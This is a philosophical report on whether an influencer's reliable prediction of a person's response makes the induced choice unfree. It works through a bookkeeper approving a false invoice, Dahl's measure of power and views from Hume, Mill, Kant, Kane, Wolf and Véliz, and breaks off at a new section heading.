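# Does reliably predicting a person's response make the choice they are induced to make unfree?

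## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers generally use "free will" to mean the control over one's choices that a person needs to deserve praise or blame for them. They have argued since antiquity about what that control consists of and whether anybody has it. A narrower question is whether your choice is still free when someone who knows you well can predict, with near certainty, that a given request, offer or argument will get you to make it.

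Suppose Mara, a bookkeeper at a building firm, has an invoice from a timber merchant that she knows is false, because the delivery it bills for never arrived. Her adviser, an outside accountant who has worked with her for years, wants the firm to pay it. He is 99% sure she will approve it if he sends her a message saying that the merchant, an old friend of hers, cannot pay his staff this month. He sends the message, which is true, and adds no threat or bribe. Mara reads it, thinks for a few minutes and approves the invoice.

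Did she choose freely? She knew what she was approving, and nobody forced her. But the adviser had worked out which of the things he might say would get her approval, and then said it, so from his side, getting her approval looks much like entering the right code.

In this report, the adviser is the influencer, a term for any person or system trying to get someone to act, and Mara is the target. Her approval is an induced choice, meaning one made because of something the influencer said, offered or arranged. His forecast is a reliable prediction if forecasts like it would be right nearly every time in cases of this kind.

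The answer matters because the adviser is likely to rely on it. If an auditor finds the invoice, the adviser can say that he only wrote to Mara and that she chose freely. English judges take that sort of reply seriously. The legal commentary *Causing trouble* (2007) covers a leading case, R v Kennedy, in which Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the death, on the principle that one person does not cause another to act if the other "makes a voluntary and informed decision" to act that way. The AI company Anthropic draws a related distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The constitution generally counts harm that Claude does directly as worse than harm that Claude facilitates and that occurs "via the free actions of a third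 party". If a message from Claude would get a certain person to do harm 99 times in 100, whether that harm counts as the less serious kind depends on whether the person acted freely.

### Foreseeing, causing and controlling

"He got her to do it" can mean that the adviser foresaw Mara's approval, that he caused it, or that he controlled it.

Predicting what someone will do requires only knowledge. A colleague who also knows Mara well and has seen the adviser's message could be just as sure of what Mara will do. If the colleague says nothing, she has predicted Mara's choice as well as the adviser has, without doing anything to Mara.

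A cause must make a difference to what happens. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives a two-part test for what he calls a difference-making cause. He applies it to a person's own mental states, such as an intention to vote yes that causes the person to raise an arm, but it also works for messages. The adviser's message passes if Mara would not have approved without it, and would also have approved if she had received it in other, similar circumstances. People are seldom that consistent, so a graded measure is more useful. The effect of the message is the probability that Mara approves with it minus the probability that she approves without it. If she would have approved 5 times in 100 without the message, the effect is 94 percentage points. If she was already inclined to help her friend and would have approved 98 times in 100 without it, the effect is one percentage point.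 The adviser's forecast is 99% in both cases, so the accuracy of the forecast does not show how large the message's effect is.

Lawyers often mean something stronger by "cause". The judges in Kennedy quoted Glanville Williams, a scholar of criminal law, who wrote that urging someone to act may make the act "very much more likely" and still not cause it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. Williams held that the person's own decision starts a new chain of causation. So two people could agree on every probability in Mara's case and still disagree about whether the adviser caused her to approve, because one means that the adviser made a difference to her choice and the other is using "cause" in Williams's stronger sense.

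Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes controlling something from causing it by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a ball causes its flight but can't change it after letting go, whereas the pilot of a model aircraft can keep correcting its course. A definition that List takes from the philosopher Adina Roskies helps make this precise: a control variable is a parameter whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else. By that standard, the adviser has a lot of control over Mara if her decisions follow his wishes across a range of cases, so that he can send one message to get her to approve, another to get her to refuse, and a further one to bring her back to the choice he wants if she wavers. He has much less control if he has found only one message that works on one invoice, even if its effect was 94 points.

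Whatever control he has does not by itself mean that Mara lacks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, performing any action, even an unfree one, involves active control over what one does, and acting freely involves an especially valuable kind of active control. Mara's approval was an action, unlike a sneeze, so the dispute is about whether she had the especially valuable kind.

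### Determinism and the positions on it

Much of the theory that bears on Mara's case was developed in response to a different threat to freedom, determinism, which is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. Determinism is easily confused with fatalism, the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Carl Hoefer distinguishes the two in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. If Mara's approval were fated, she would have given it even if the adviser had never written to her. If determinism is true, his writing, her reading and her few minutes of thought all help bring about her approval.

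Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if it was determined. Thomas Hobbes held an early form of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), he thought a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. Later compatibilists require more, since a person who is hallucinating may also do what she wants without meeting any obstacle. In a recent survey that List cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

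Incompatibilism is the view that no determined choice is free. Incompatibilists can still think that people are free, because determinism may be false. Those who believe that some choices are free, and therefore not determined, are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to the political doctrine. Free-will sceptics conclude that nobody ever has free will in the sense that matters for blame.

None of these positions is directly about advisers, and Mara's story leaves open whether determinism is true. The image of a puppet connects the two subjects. Hoefer imagines a demon who knows the state of the world a century before your birth, predicts your whole life from it, and watches you live it like a marionette unaware of its strings. He adds that the strings are what alarm us, whether or not any demon ever makes the prediction. In Mara's case there certainly is a predictor, but it is hard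 to say whether he controls her as a puppeteer would. Those who think he does argue that when someone can induce a choice so dependably, the choice is a mechanism that person operates.

### What "free" can require

People who disagree about whether Mara was free may have different requirements for freedom. One requirement is real alternatives, meaning that she must have been able to reject the invoice. Philosophers have read "able" in two main ways. On the conditional reading, Mara was able to reject the invoice if she would have rejected it had she chosen to. That is plainly true of her, but it can also be true of people who had no such ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compatibilism gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black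 one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't have wanted to, so she wasn't able to pick it up. If the adviser's message left Mara as unable to want to refuse as Danielle is to want the blond puppy, the conditional reading would still count Mara as able to reject the invoice.

On the stricter, categorical reading, Mara had an alternative only if it was possible for her to reject the invoice with everything up to the moment of choice exactly as it was, including the message, her character and the state of her brain. If determinism is true, nobody ever has an alternative in this sense. The remaining 1% in the adviser's forecast doesn't show that Mara had one, since it may reflect only what he doesn't know about her.

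Some philosophers deny that responsibility requires alternatives. In Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black wants this to happen and has secretly arranged to make Jones shoot if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never does, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he did it for his own reasons, and many readers judge him fully responsible. Philosophers still dispute whether the example works, partly because critics doubt that Black could read the signs with certainty unless something had already determined Jones's decision.

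A second demand is that the choice be responsive to reasons, meaning that it would have been different had the target been given good enough reasons against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) sets out the best-developed version, which comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They apply the test to the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning the way the action came about. The person must be able to understand reasons, including moral ones. There must also be at least one possible situation, with the same laws of nature and the same mechanism at work, in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise and the mechanism leads her to do otherwise for that reason. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors whatever reasons he has to go out fails the test.

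To apply the test to Mara, we keep her few minutes of thought as they were and change what she has to think about. She might learn that the merchant gambled the wages away, or that approving the invoice will cost a colleague his job. If she would then reject the invoice for that reason, her choice passes. The test is easy to pass, since one such situation is enough. The adviser's 99% has little bearing on the result because his forecast concerns only the message he sent. He could be that sure of her response to it and have no idea how she would respond to news about a colleague's job.

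The remaining requirement is that Mara be the source of her act in the sense that matters for responsibility. Aristotle counted an act as voluntary when its origin is in the person and the person is aware of the particular circumstances. Mara was aware of them, since she knew that the timber never came. It is harder to say whether the act originated in her, because it may have originated in the adviser. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that every determination of the will is caused either by the person or by some other being, and that if another being causes it, even "by means and instruments", the act belongs to that being alone. If the adviser's message counts as such an instrument, then on Reid's view the approval was the adviser's act.

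Incompatibilists who press this demand usually require Mara to be the *ultimate* source of her act, meaning that something necessary for the act must originate with her and nothing independent of her may have been sufficient to produce it. If determinism is true, no one meets this condition. Many compatibilists require less. Frankfurt and Gary Watson started a line of theories on which a person is the source of an action when it comes from motives she identifies with, rather than from motives she may experience as alien, such as an addict's craving. On such a theory, it matters how Mara regards her loyalty to the merchant. The adviser could be 99% sure of her response whether she stands by that loyalty or has spent years trying to give in less easily.

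### Deception, coercion and the division of blame

Two other questions are closely related to this one. The first is whether the adviser deceived or coerced Mara. The judges in Kennedy listed youth, vulnerability, duress, deception and mistake among the exceptions to the general assumption that adults decide freely. If the merchant could in fact pay his staff, or if the adviser had threatened to have Mara dismissed, her approval could be called unfree on familiar grounds, without any appeal to the forecast. The example leaves out lies and threats to isolate the question of whether the forecast makes her approval unfree.

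The boundary is not always clear, as a recent murder case shows. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal proceeded on the basis that Field had given Peter Farquhar whisky in person and had meant him to die. Farquhar knew that it was whisky and drank it willingly, and Field's counsel relied on that voluntary act. David Perry, for the prosecution, replied that the decision was not "informed", since Farquhar did not know that Field wanted him dead. Mara's adviser also conceals something from her, namely that he has worked out her answer in advance. Anyone who thinks this silence amounts to deception can change the example so that he tells her. If she still approves, the question remains whether his forecast makes her choice unfree.

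The other neighbouring question is how to divide the blame between Mara and the adviser. Finding that she chose freely would not clear him. Williams pointed out that lawyers had to develop the idea of an accomplice because they did not regard the instigator as causing the crime: "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." On this view, if Mara decided freely, she is the principal and the adviser could be convicted as her accomplice. Kennedy could not be convicted even as an accomplice, because Bosque committed no crime by injecting himself and so there was no offence to assist. Mara's adviser could hardly rely on the same defence, since knowingly approving a false invoice is very likely fraud.

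## The argument that foreseen compliance is an operated mechanism

Someone who thinks that the adviser operated Mara could argue as follows.

1. The influencer knows with near certainty that the message will produce the act.
2. The influencer sends the message in order to produce the act.
3. Whoever can reliably produce an event by a chosen input controls that event.
4. If another person controls an act, the one who performs it does not perform it freely.

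Therefore the target does not perform the act freely.

The adviser seems to satisfy the first two premises as the example is described. Premise 2 also distinguishes him from the colleague who foresaw the approval but sent nothing. Premise 3 is the rule we apply to machines. If you can turn on a lamp by pressing a switch, you control the lamp, even if you don't know how the wiring lights it.

Applied to Mara, this rule makes her few minutes of thought part of the mechanism, though we would normally cite them as evidence that she decided for herself. A defender of the argument can grant that she read the message, weighed it and made up her mind, and reply that this is how the mechanism gets from input to output. The fact that the forecast is only 99% certain does little to show that she was free, because a switch that fails one time in a hundred still controls the lamp. For the same reason,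 the argument requires only very high reliability, not determinism.

### Support for the premises

The best-known protest against being predictable comes from the narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novella *Notes from Underground* (1864). He is arguing with imaginary gentlemen who expect science to tabulate all human actions "like tables of logarithms up to 108,000". If anyone ever finds the formula for a man's desires, he says, the man will stop being human and become "an organ-stop or something of the sort". Elsewhere he uses the image of a piano key. Both images move directly from predictability to control, because an instrument's parts respond reliably so that someone can play it.

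He also expects the gentlemen to protest that nobody is touching his will and that they only want it to coincide, of its own accord, with his real interests. He asks what free will can be left "when we come to tabulation and arithmetic". So he would not be persuaded if the adviser said that Mara only did what she wanted, and to that extent he supports premise 4.

But there is no adviser in the underground man's story. The laws of nature press the keys, and he imagines losing his freedom when someone proves to him that he made a rude gesture because he *could not help* making it. Mara's adviser has proved no such thing about her. The underground man also does not conclude that people are piano keys. He says that a man shown the proof will do something perverse, or go mad on purpose, to refute it. He thinks the table of predicted actions will fail because people are wilful, whereas the argument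 about Mara is that she is unfree because the forecast succeeds. His rebel also has to see the table before he can defy it, and Mara never sees the forecast.

Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, gives premise 4 much better support. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he described covert nonconstraining control, in which controllers get their way by arranging what people want, so that the people they control feel no frustration and have nothing to resent. His usual example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a rural community whose planners have conditioned the residents since childhood to want only what they can have. Kane (2019), in *Dimensions of Responsibility*, distinguishes freedom of action, the power to express the will you already have, from freedom of will, the power to form it. The residents of Walden Two can act on their wishes, but they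 lack freedom of will because the planners formed those wishes. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, reports that many philosophers find it strongly intuitive that a person isn't free when a manipulator has covertly shaped the mental states she acts on.

*Selective Hard Compatibilism* (Russell, 2010) explains why incompatibilists think control like this need not damage the target's reasoning. If so, Mara's clear head does not rule out such control. Suppose an agent has a working capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. Nobody acts on every good reason, so she will follow her reasons in some circumstances and fail to in others. If determinism is true, the make-up of her capacity settles which circumstances are which. A controller who installed the capacity could therefore choose in advance when she succeeds and when she fails, without damaging the capacity.

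Compatibilists disagree about whether such an agent is free and responsible. Those Russell calls hard compatibilists accept that she may be, and so reject premise 4 for at least some controllers. Soft compatibilists say she is not, because someone else designed her capacity. They then have to explain why the design matters, since another agent might have an identical capacity from natural causes, deliberate in the same way and do the same thing. Russell finds their explanations arbitrary.

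Mara's case differs from these because Skinner's planners and Russell's controller make the person, while the adviser chose only the circumstances in which Mara, whose character and loyalty were already formed, would decide. A defender of the argument can reply that this difference hardly matters, because if a given character in given circumstances yields a given act, someone who wants the act can get it by picking the circumstances just as surely as by building the character. That seems right about how to get the act. But anyone who speaks to another person picks part of the circumstances in which that person decides. If that were enough for the kind of control that removes freedom, premise 4 would imply that a great deal of ordinary conversation makes people's choices unfree.

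Kane himself does not draw the argument's conclusion. In *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, he discusses Martin Luther, who reportedly said when he broke with Rome that he could do no other. Kane grants that this may have been literally true and that Luther could still have been fully responsible, provided he had made himself that sort of man through earlier struggles in which he could have chosen otherwise. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions. On this view, Mara's approval could be free even if the adviser's forecast had been certain, so long as she had become such a loyal friend partly through self-forming actions.

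Conversely, Kane describes a world in which God sets everyone's motives in advance but leaves room for chance, so that an assassin bent on killing a prime minister may twitch and hit an aide instead. People there are harder to predict than Luther was, and Kane thinks they have no free will.

Kane does think that a forecaster would have difficulty predicting the self-forming choices themselves. Since 1985 he has argued that a controller who waits for a reliable sign of what someone is about to choose will not find one if the choice is undetermined until it happens. So if the adviser can be 99% sure, Kane would suspect that Mara was acting from a will she already had. Whether she was free would then depend on who had formed that will, which the adviser's forecast does not help to establish.

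Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist formerly at Harvard Business School, gives the most developed account of prediction as a business. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) she argues that companies such as Google and Facebook turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell them to firms that want to know what people will do next. Better predictions are worth more, and according to Zuboff the surest way to improve them is to intervene, so competition pushes the companies from watching behaviour towards shaping it. *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, an excerpt in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says that in advertising a more predictable consumer brings a higher return, and asks whether people are being made to act more predictably as a result.

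This is good support for premise 2, because it describes influencers who want predictions because they want the behaviour. It also makes premise 3 more believable, since the companies would be paying for interventions they expect to work. It offers little support for premise 1, because a company can have a great deal of power over a market while predicting each individual's behaviour poorly. Suppose a hypothetical advertisement raises the probability of a purchase from 2% to 3% for each of a million people. The seller gains 10,000 purchases but still can't say that any particular person will probably buy.

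In April 2026 Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Prophecy*, a history and critique of prediction from the oracle at Delphi to AI. Martin Cohen's review in The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), quotes the lesson she most wants readers to remember: "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." Véliz goes further in her own summary of the book, *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, writing that being able to predict what people will do is a sign of "manipulation and tyranny", and that predictions about people become more accurate "because we are determining what they will do". Her extreme example is that you can easily predict where someone will be tomorrow if you have locked him in jail.

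Control does make people predictable, but premises 1 to 3 need the reverse inference, from predictability to control. You can predict where most people with a job will be on Monday morning, although they are not locked up. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (2026), an essay for *The Economist* published the same week as the book, Véliz says only that if we know what someone will do tomorrow, there is "a good chance" that we are determining it. This is a claim about what usually explains accurate predictions, so it could be true of lenders and employers without being true of the adviser.

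Several of her examples also concern what other people do to the person in the forecast. In a podcast (Véliz and Green 2026, *Prophecy*), she describes a hiring algorithm that rates an applicant unemployable. Every company uses much the same algorithm, so nobody hires him, and the companies can then call the algorithm 99.9% accurate. The forecast has power over the applicant's life, but the employers' choices, not his, fulfil it. She gives the principle behind the example in an earlier essay, which Pennington (2022) quotes: if we treat people according to a forecast, "we are not giving them the opportunity to act freely" and prove it wrong. An employer who throws away an application takes that opportunity away, whereas the adviser wrote to Mara and waited to see what she would do.

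### Accuracy and effect

One of Véliz's stories shows what is missing from premise 1. An astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. This alarmed the king, because the man either had extraordinary foresight or had murdered her to prove himself right. The prediction was equally accurate in both cases, so Louis could not tell from its accuracy which was true.

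The earlier figures for Mara showed that the adviser's forecast leaves the same thing open. To see what this does to the argument, imagine two versions of her, again with invented figures. Both approve the invoice with probability 0.99 if they get the message. The willing Mara has all but decided to help her friend already, and would have approved with probability 0.97 if the adviser had written nothing. The reluctant Mara would have approved with probability 0.02. The effect of the message is therefore

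- 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02 for the willing Mara, and
- 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 for the reluctant Mara.

If the adviser sends a hundred messages like this one, he can expect 99 approvals from either woman, but about 97 of the willing Mara's would have come anyway. Assume that the message never puts her off approving. Then the chance that any given approval of hers happened because of the message is 0.02/0.99, or about 2%. For the reluctant Mara it is 0.97/0.99, or about 98%. (Dropping the assumption changes little. Without the message the willing Mara would have refused only 3 times in 100, so the message can't account for more than about 3 of her 99 approvals.)

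This exposes an ambiguity in the word "produce". If premise 1 means only that the approval will follow the message, it is true of both women, but premise 3 doesn't apply, since an event can reliably follow something you do without your controlling it. If a pedestrian crossing's lights run on a fixed timer and its button is connected to nothing, anyone who presses the button will see the lights change every time, but they don't control the lights. If premise 1 means that the message will *bring about* the approval, premise 3 does apply, but the adviser needs to know what Mara would do without a message as well as how she responds to one.

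He may well not know whether he is dealing with the willing Mara or the reluctant one. If he has always sent a message when he wanted something, his excellent record of success doesn't show which one she is. To find out, he would have to hold some messages back and see what happened.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, built a measure of power on this comparison in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He starts from the idea that you have power over someone to the extent that you can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. He imagines standing on a street corner and "commanding" the drivers to keep to the right. They all obey, but this doesn't prove he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic left or right, when most of it would have gone straight ahead, does have power over the drivers.

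Dahl calls the amount of your power *M*, after the German *Macht*. Like the effect of a message, it is *p*₁, the probability of the response if you act, minus *p*₂, the probability if you don't. In his example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Asking politely leaves the chance at 1%, so asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. Threatening to fail him raises it to 99%, so *M* is 0.98.

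By Dahl's measure, *M*, the adviser has almost no power over the willing Mara and nearly as much over the reluctant Mara as Dahl has over Jones. The accuracy of his predictions only loosely limits his power. With *p*₁ at 0.99, *M* can be anything from −0.01 to 0.99, depending on *p*₂. A much less accurate influencer can also have much more power than he has over the willing Mara. If a message raises the probability of compliance from 0.02 to 0.50, forecasts of compliance will be wrong half the time, yet *M* is 0.48, twenty-four times the adviser's effect on the willing Mara.

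Véliz's suspicion is still partly right. *M* can never be larger than *p*₁, so anyone who has an effect of 0.97, and knows it, can also predict compliance with a probability of at least 0.97. Someone who knows they have near-total power over a response, as a jailer does, can therefore predict it accurately. But predicting a response accurately doesn't show that the predictor has such power.

Dahl's measure is narrower than the argument's idea of control in one respect and broader in another. It is narrower because *M* measures the effect of one action on one response. Suppose the adviser could also send a second message, saying that the police are investigating the merchant, which would get even the willing Mara to refuse 99 times in 100. Since she would refuse only 3 times in 100 if he stayed silent, his power to make her refuse is 0.96. The message he actually sent had an effect of only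 0.02, but it would be misleading to conclude from this that he had no control over the invoice. He could have got either outcome, and he happened to want what she was going to do anyway. So a small effect doesn't show a lack of control unless we also know what else the influencer could have done.

It is broader because Dahl leaves out what the influencer wants and what he knows. In one of his examples, whenever a father asks his son to stay in and mow the lawn, the son goes swimming instead. The father's *M* for mowing is negative, and he has a large effect on his son without getting his way. Premise 2 excludes such cases by requiring that the influencer aim at the act. The formula also leaves out what the influencer knows. If the merchant had written to Mara himself in desperation, with no idea how she would answer, the same news might have had the same effect. Dahl deliberately avoids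 asking whether power is a kind of causation, and he uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. That is harmless when comparing senators, but the choice among those words matters a good deal in an argument about freedom.

### From effect to unfreedom

Suppose the defender rests the argument on the reluctant Mara instead of the willing one. The adviser knows that she will almost certainly approve if he writes and almost certainly won't if he doesn't. This is a much better case for saying that he produced her approval, but does it follow that she didn't give it freely?

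Suppose a thirsty person with nothing to drink has a 2% chance of drinking in the next few minutes, say because someone else might come by with a bottle. If you offer her a glass of water, the chance rises to 99%. You foresaw that she would drink, you made the offer so that she would, and the effect is 0.97, the same as with the reluctant Mara. Yet hardly anyone would say that she drank unfreely. If anything, your offer gave her a choice she didn't have before.

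| Case | Probability with the message | Probability without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing Mara | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Reluctant Mara | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Jones, under threat of failing | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Thirsty person, offered water | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

Jones and the thirsty person score almost the same on this measure. Many people would say that the threat to Jones interfered with his freedom, and the offer of water plainly didn't interfere with hers. So the size of an effect can't be what makes an act unfree, and the reluctant Mara's 0.97 doesn't show whether she is more like Jones or the thirsty person.

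The argument works only if "control" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4, but either way of reading the word makes one of them false. If controlling an act only means being able to produce it reliably by a chosen input, premise 3 is true almost by definition, but then you controlled the drinking, and premise 4 is false. If control means what Skinner's planners have over the residents of Walden Two, premise 4 becomes plausible, at least to people who share Kane's intuition. But premise 3 is then false, because you can reliably get a thirsty person to drink without having anything like that control over her.

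A defender might limit premise 4 to acts that are bad for the target or that she ought not to do, which would exclude the thirsty person's act but still cover Mara's. But suppose the adviser had instead written that a colleague would be blamed for the false invoice, and this had led Mara to report it, with the same probabilities as before. It would be odd if she reported the fraud freely but approved it unfreely, when in both cases he found the true sentence that would move her and sent it. Perhaps we are readier to complain of an influence when it leads to harm, but the harm is a good reason to blame the adviser and doesn't bear on whether Mara was free.

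It is more promising to look at how the influence works. The adviser seems to have manipulated Mara, while handing water to a thirsty person isn't manipulation. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, but they agree far less about how to tell which influences are manipulative. The disputes over "nudges", subtle and non-coercive changes to how people make decisions, are one example. So calling the message manipulative doesn't settle the matter without an explanation of what makes it manipulative.

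To show that Mara was unfree, then, a defender needs to know what she would have done without the message, and what the adviser could have got her to do with a different one. Those facts concern how much control he had, and better forecasts of her response to the message he sent would not establish them. The defender also needs to identify a difference between how the message got her approval and how the offer of water did, and explain why that difference takes freedom away. The difference might be that someone else had formed the loyalty he was relying on, as Kane's examples suggest, or that no reason against paying could have moved her once she had read about the merchant's staff.

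## The compatibilist reply that reasons make choices predictable

Compatibilists can explain why the offer of water leaves a thirsty person free even though her response is almost certain. She has an excellent reason to drink and recognises it, so anyone who knows she is thirsty can predict what she will do. On this view, people are often predictable because they respond sensibly to reasons, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that a choice is unfree. Whether this explanation applies to Mara depends on which facts about her made the adviser so sure.

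### Hume and Mill on foreseeable conduct

David Hume, in "Of Liberty and Necessity" in his first *Enquiry* (1748), collects cases in which we rely on people's choices as confidently as we rely on physical objects. A prisoner with no money for bribes works on the walls and bars of his cell because he expects them to give way sooner than the gaoler. Hume is as sure that an honest and wealthy friend won't stab him for his silver inkstand as he is that his new, solidly built house won't fall down. He grants that the friend could suddenly go mad, just as a sudden earthquake could bring down the house, but he is certain that the friend won't hold his hand in the fire until it burns away.

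Nobody would say the friend is unfree when he keeps his hand out of the fire. Hume defines liberty as only a power to act or not to act "according to the determinations of the will", and he thinks everyone who isn't a prisoner in chains has it. Mara had this power, since she would have rejected the invoice if she had chosen to. But this is the conditional reading of ability, which is wrong about Danielle and the blond puppy, so freedom must require something more.

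Hume also thinks that blame depends on the same regularity that makes forecasts possible. An act is over in a moment, he argues, and we hold it against the person only because it came from something lasting in her character. This is also why we blame people less for what they do in haste than for what they have thought over. If Mara's approval had nothing to do with her loyalties or her attitude to the firm's money, there would be nothing in *her* to blame. Surprising acts can still be blameworthy. Hume points out that an obliging man may give a peevish answer because he has toothache or has missed his dinner, and someone who knew that might have predicted it. But a lasting cause isn't enough to make a choice free, since an addict's craving can last as long as Mara's loyalty to her friend and be as good a basis for a forecast.

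John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), comes closer to the adviser's case because he considers predictions made by people who know us well. He observes that we don't feel any less free when our close friends are sure how we will act, and that we may even resent their doubt. Mara would presumably be hurt if the adviser wondered whether she might steal from the petty cash. She might also be hurt to learn that he was 99% sure she would approve a false invoice, but then she would be objecting to his opinion of her honesty, and an estimate of 50% would hardly make her feel better.

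Mill blames much of the trouble on the word "necessity", which leads people to confuse the claim that an action will certainly follow from its causes with the claim that nothing could have prevented it. In his example, someone without air will die whatever anyone does, whereas someone who has swallowed poison may survive if he gets an antidote in time. Both deaths have causes, but we call only the first one necessary. Mill thinks human actions are like the poisoning because, except in some cases of mania, no single motive is so strong that no other motive could counteract it. So the adviser could be right that Mara will approve, even if she would refuse should the right opposing thought occur to her in time. This requires more than Hume's definition does, and by making an exception for mania, Mill accepts that no other motive could have prevented some predictable acts.

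### Kant's eclipse

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), also holds that predictable conduct can be free. If we knew all of a man's motives and everything that would act on them, he writes, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, "and nevertheless we may maintain that the man is free". But his grounds are quite different from Hume's, and he had only contempt for the kind of freedom Hume defends.

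Kant reasons that every event in time follows necessarily from earlier events, and that the past is no longer in anyone's power. If people existed only in time, nobody would ever act freely. Some philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by calling an action free when its causes lie inside the person, in her own ideas and desires. Kant calls this "a wretched subterfuge". The causes that move a clock's hands are also inside the clock, and thoughts have past causes just as the movements of springs do, so it makes no difference that Mara's approval came about through her thoughts. This freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a meat-roasting device that turns by itself once wound up. Kant mentions Leibniz here, not Hume, but the criticism applies equally to Hume's power of acting according to one's will.

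Kant's own solution is to distinguish the person as she appears in time from the person as she is in herself, outside time. Predicting her conduct as we predict an eclipse concerns only the person as she appears. On this view, Mara's approval was the necessary result of earlier events, but as a being outside time she could have withheld it, and she is responsible for the whole character that appears in her conduct. Kant finds support for this in conscience, since a man may explain his offence as the natural result of bad habits he let develop and still be unable to stop reproaching himself.

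According to Ware's *Kant on Freedom* (2023), scholars largely agree that the mature Kant rejected compatibilism. Allen Wood called him a compatibilist in 1984, meaning that Kant thought freedom and natural necessity could coexist, but Kant thought this was possible only because natural necessity doesn't extend to things as they are in themselves. Anyone who doesn't believe in the timeless self therefore can't cite the eclipse passage in support of Hume. Kant does agree with Hume and Mill that the forecast isn't what threatens freedom. The past would be just as far out of Mara's power if nobody had ever calculated anything from it.

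### People who could hardly have done otherwise

List gives a modern version of the reply that doesn't rely on a timeless self. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else at restaurants, but what he orders is still up to him. List argues that people are often predictable because they choose for reasons that a predictor can understand. He doesn't require unpredictability for free will, which he attributes to anything that acts on beliefs and desires in pursuit of goals, has alternative courses of action to choose from, and has intentions that make the difference to what it does.

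Not all predictable behaviour comes about in this way, and List doesn't claim that it does. You could predict a compulsive hand-washer's behaviour as reliably as List's friends predict his orders. So his argument shows that we can't infer that a choice is unfree just because it is predictable, but it leaves open whether the adviser was relying on Mara's reasons or on something more like a compulsion.

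List's second condition puts him at odds with Dennett about Luther's reported statement that he could do no other. In *Elbow Room* (1984), as List recounts, Dennett accepts that Luther was apparently unable to act otherwise but still counts his choice as free, because Luther was the author of what he did. Dennett doesn't need to appeal to Luther's earlier struggles, as Kane does. List thinks Luther did have an alternative. Luther could not have recanted *without abandoning his values*, which he wasn't prepared to do, but a person can have a choice between two options while firmly rejecting one of them. In later work, Dennett defends a broad sense of "possible" in which people have alternatives even if determinism is true, so List disagrees with only part of what Dennett has written. Mara might say that she "couldn't" let her friend down. List would hold that she still had an alternative if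 she meant that she wasn't willing to, while on Dennett's earlier view her approval could be free even if she meant it literally.

Wolf (1980) argues in *Asymmetrical freedom* that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free, in the sense that responsibility requires, even if she could not have done otherwise, while someone who does the wrong thing is free only if she could have. *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992), a review of Wolf's later book on the subject, describes her example of a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in without stopping to think. The woman understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she can't stand by, but she still deserves praise. A kleptomaniac who can't help stealing doesn't deserve blame, because he lacks the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons.

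Anyone who knew the swimmer well could have predicted the rescue, and Wolf would see no threat to her freedom in that. Mara has a weaker claim to have acted freely, because approving a false invoice is wrong. On Wolf's view, she did it freely only if she could recognise why she should refuse and act on that reason. This gives a principled basis for the verdict, which looked odd before, that Mara might report a fraud freely and approve one unfreely, even though the adviser had found the sentence that would persuade her in both cases. The verdict would be correct if she couldn't have refused, but her inability to refuse would make her unfree regardless of the harm she did.

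Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. Their counterexample works like Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black. Joe pushes a child off a pier for his own reasons and never triggers the device in his brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered, so he is to blame for an act he could not have avoided. They allow that a narrower asymmetry would survive this example if it covered only cases in which whatever made the act unavoidable also helped produce it. They doubt that this narrower thesis would relieve the traditional worries about free will, but it is the relevant one for Mara. She acted on the adviser's message, whereas Joe's device was never triggered, so if the message did make refusal impossible, it also helped produce her approval. Mayr (2019), in *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, has since argued that responsibility for praiseworthy acts can't generally presuppose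 that the person could have acted otherwise. That supports Wolf's view of the swimmer but doesn't settle what Mara needs.

### Testing a choice by changing the reasons

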